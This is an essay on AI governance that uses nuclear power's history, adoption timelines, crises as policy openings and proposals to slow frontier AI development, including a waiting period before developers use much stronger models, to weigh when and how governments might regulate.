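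Purchasing rules can also carry a government's politics into products that other people use. A July 2025 order by President Trump requires language models bought by federal agencies to follow principles the administration considers politically neutral. Companies that don't want to maintain a separate government version may change the one they sell to everyone.

#### Making it easier to switch

Portability rules make it easier to leave a supplier. The European Union's Data Act requires cloud companies to help customers move to competitors and, from January 2027, bans switching fees. These rules help most when the customer mainly needs to move files, and less when a bank has spent a year testing how one model handles complaints and would have to test a new one.

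The leading supplier usually has the least reason to cooperate, because compatibility lets rivals compete for all its customers and brings it few new ones. Greenstein finds that rivals are more willing to make their products work together when they produce different parts of a system. AI companies' quick adoption of MCP, which connects their models to other companies' tools, fits this finding. Governments therefore have less reason to require such connections than to require companies to let users take their saved memories and settings to a rival.

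A government that requires a particular technical format may make that format hard to change. Leaving the choice to an industry committee is also risky because large companies can supply the engineers who write the standard, while users are scattered and rarely take part. Committees also tend to favor existing technology. A safer rule would specify what users must be able to do, such as move a year of records in a day, and let the format change.

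#### Licensing and testing models

A licensing requirement lets a government stop a model before it causes harm, but only if tests can detect the danger and officials are willing to refuse a license. A requirement that covers only public releases would miss models that companies use internally, including for AI research.

The government would also have to find independent experts. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. If most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them, a regulator could easily make a similar mistake. Public funding for outside evaluators would help, as would rules that stop companies from hiding inconvenient results.

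### How American nuclear power gained and lost momentum

Nuclear power shows that a government can commit an industry to a design, and that an industry can stop growing despite strong government support. In the late 1950s, about a dozen types of reactor were competing, with no clear winner. Light-water reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The US Navy had chosen them for its submarines because they were compact. The first large American civilian nuclear plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, also used one. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen light-water plants at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them.

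The Navy chose a light-water reactor for a submarine, and unintentionally helped determine which kind power stations would use. By the time utilities were ready to buy, engineers knew more about light-water reactors than about any other kind. In a 1990 study, Robin Cowan argued that this early experience gave light water a lead that other designs couldn't overcome, even though many experts considered it inferior.

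The claim that light water was inferior is the weakest part of this account. Britain and France both began with gas-cooled reactors and had national industries with reason to defend them, but France switched to light water in 1969, and Britain chose it for Sizewell B, its last reactor of the century. Cowan could answer that light water was better by then only because it had received more development. Canada kept building heavy-water reactors, so a country could sustain a different choice if it was willing to pay for it.

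In 2010, Arnulf Grubler found that French light-water reactors became more expensive as the country built more of them, though studies with better data found a smaller increase. If costs didn't fall with experience, light water's advantage must have come from something else, such as trained operators, fuel suppliers and regulators who already knew the design.

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973. Then energy prices rose, and growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to about 3%. Over ten years, demand roughly doubles at 7% but grows by about a third at 3%, so a utility that had planned for the faster rate would have had almost 50% more capacity than it needed. High interest rates and changing safety requirements also made unfinished plants more expensive.

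Utilities eventually canceled more than 100 reactors, including every one they ordered from 1974 to 1978. Orders had nearly stopped before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, so the accident added to the delays and costs but can't have started the decline. The industry had government support, skilled engineers and two powerful manufacturers, but utilities still didn't want plants whose power they couldn't sell.

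Growth in American nuclear power stalled, but the industry kept using the same type of reactor. Light-water reactors generate all of the country's nuclear power, which is nearly a fifth of its electricity, and the two reactors added at Georgia's Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 are of this type too. If AI followed the same pattern, a fall in demand could stop the construction of new data centers while people continued using transformers and CUDA in existing ones. But a data center takes a few years to build, compared with ten for a nuclear plant, so its owner can respond sooner to falling demand.

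Safety rules did the most to stop new nuclear reactors when demand was already weak and borrowing was expensive. Similar rules for data centers would have less effect while customers were competing for every available chip, and more effect in a downturn, when the rules would be less necessary.

### How much time is there?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is more time than most people in AI believe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and changing how organizations operate. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign them around small motors. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours involved it.

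Slow adoption gives regulators time to see what goes wrong and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favor policies that make society more resilient and oppose drastic restrictions based on uncertain predictions. They worry that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create new dangers by concentrating power.

The Centre for Future Generations thinks the time left for governance to influence AI is running out quickly. The AI Act took more than three years to pass, while leading laboratories already use AI to debug code, design experiments and improve the next models. These laboratories can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, without waiting for a hospital or school to change its procedures.

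The arguments for waiting and for acting early are right about different decisions. A government can wait to see how hospitals use AI before writing detailed medical rules, because hospitals adopt new methods slowly and regulators can already stop them from using a dangerous product. It can't wait as long to set conditions on a data center whose owner is about to sign a 20-year contract, or on AI that speeds up AI research. Slow adoption also offers little protection against harms that a single user can cause.

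In the 1980s, David complained in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that governments rarely considered how their innovation policies affected adoption. AI policy has a similar gap when it concentrates on the most advanced models. Rules about who may rely on AI for a medical diagnosis or a welfare decision can change its effects without changing how anyone trains it.

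The Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki recommends experimental governance, in which officials and developers work together from an early stage and keep testing and revising the rules. This reduces the harm from a mistaken early rule. But frequent contact also gives developers many chances to influence the rules, so the process needs people who are independent enough to disagree with the developers. Genus and Stirling emphasize this concern in Collingridge's work and think later advocates of responsible innovation have neglected it.

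### Crises as openings

A crisis can make change possible after ordinary policy has stalled, because it forces quick decisions and weakens the people who could otherwise block them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., March 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that rapid international progress may have to wait for a crisis. The United States sees no reason to restrain its industry by treaty, and China won't let outsiders inspect its models.

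After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments took five months to agree on conventions for reporting nuclear accidents and helping each other respond. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 led governments to strengthen their national cybersecurity agencies.

The cases suggest that preparation matters more than the shock. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for almost 30 years when Chernobyl exploded. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) similarly notes that in politics generally, policy windows can close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance, with limits on unacceptable uses of AI. They would also give national AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis,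 set up ways to shut down a dangerous model, and create direct lines of communication between rival governments.

The paper's precedents are mostly crises that led to new rules, so they can't show how often a crisis leads to none, though the paper does discuss the poorly coordinated response to COVID-19 as a warning. A crisis can also strengthen the existing system. Several of the largest American banks came out of the 2008 financial crisis even larger, after buying failing rivals with the government's encouragement. If a failure at one AI company sent its customers to two others, emergency rules written with those two companies' help could make their larger market share permanent.

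An AI crisis might also be hard to interpret. Everyone could see that a reactor had exploded, but experts might argue for months about whether AI had caused a market crash or a cyberattack. A government that wanted to use the crisis to change policy would need to secure access to companies' records beforehand, because it might not have time to negotiate access afterwards.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

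Some people in the industry don't want to wait for a crisis. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The ability to slow down would be useful even to people who disagree about when to use it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. He opposes a general pause, but in the November essay announcing Anthropic's training delay, he outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and would let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using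 a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait could give evaluators more time than developers lose. Suppose a company's old model makes its researchers twice as fast as they would be without AI, and the new one would make them 2.5 times as fast. In a 75-day wait, the company does the equivalent of 150 days of unaided research with the old model, when it could have done 187.5 with the new one. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 37.5 days' work in 15 days, so the wait sets it back 15 days.

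If the new model would make researchers ten times as fast, the same wait sets the company back 60 days. The rule therefore slows developers most when a model would speed up research most, which is also when officials would most want time to examine it. The rule works only if the government can tell whether a company is secretly using the model, and if someone defines "much stronger".

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Parts of the plan could have that effect. If testing costs every developer $10 million a year, it takes 0.2% of a $5 billion budget and 25% of a $40 million one. Limiting the law to the leading developers would spare the smaller company this expense until it tried to become one of them.

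The support of Anthropic's rivals doesn't settle the question. Companies in a race they would all prefer to slow would want a government to enforce restraint, and so would companies that wanted to keep out newcomers. The details of the rules are better evidence. A waiting period applies only to a company with a much stronger model, so it burdens the leader most and gives others time to catch up, which makes it a poor way to protect the leader. Expensive assessments, or tests that only the largest companies know how to pass, would better support Sacks's charge.

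An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue unless Beijing adopted a similar one. American companies could accept a short delay more easily while export controls limited their Chinese rivals' access to chips, but those controls make it harder to negotiate a common rule.
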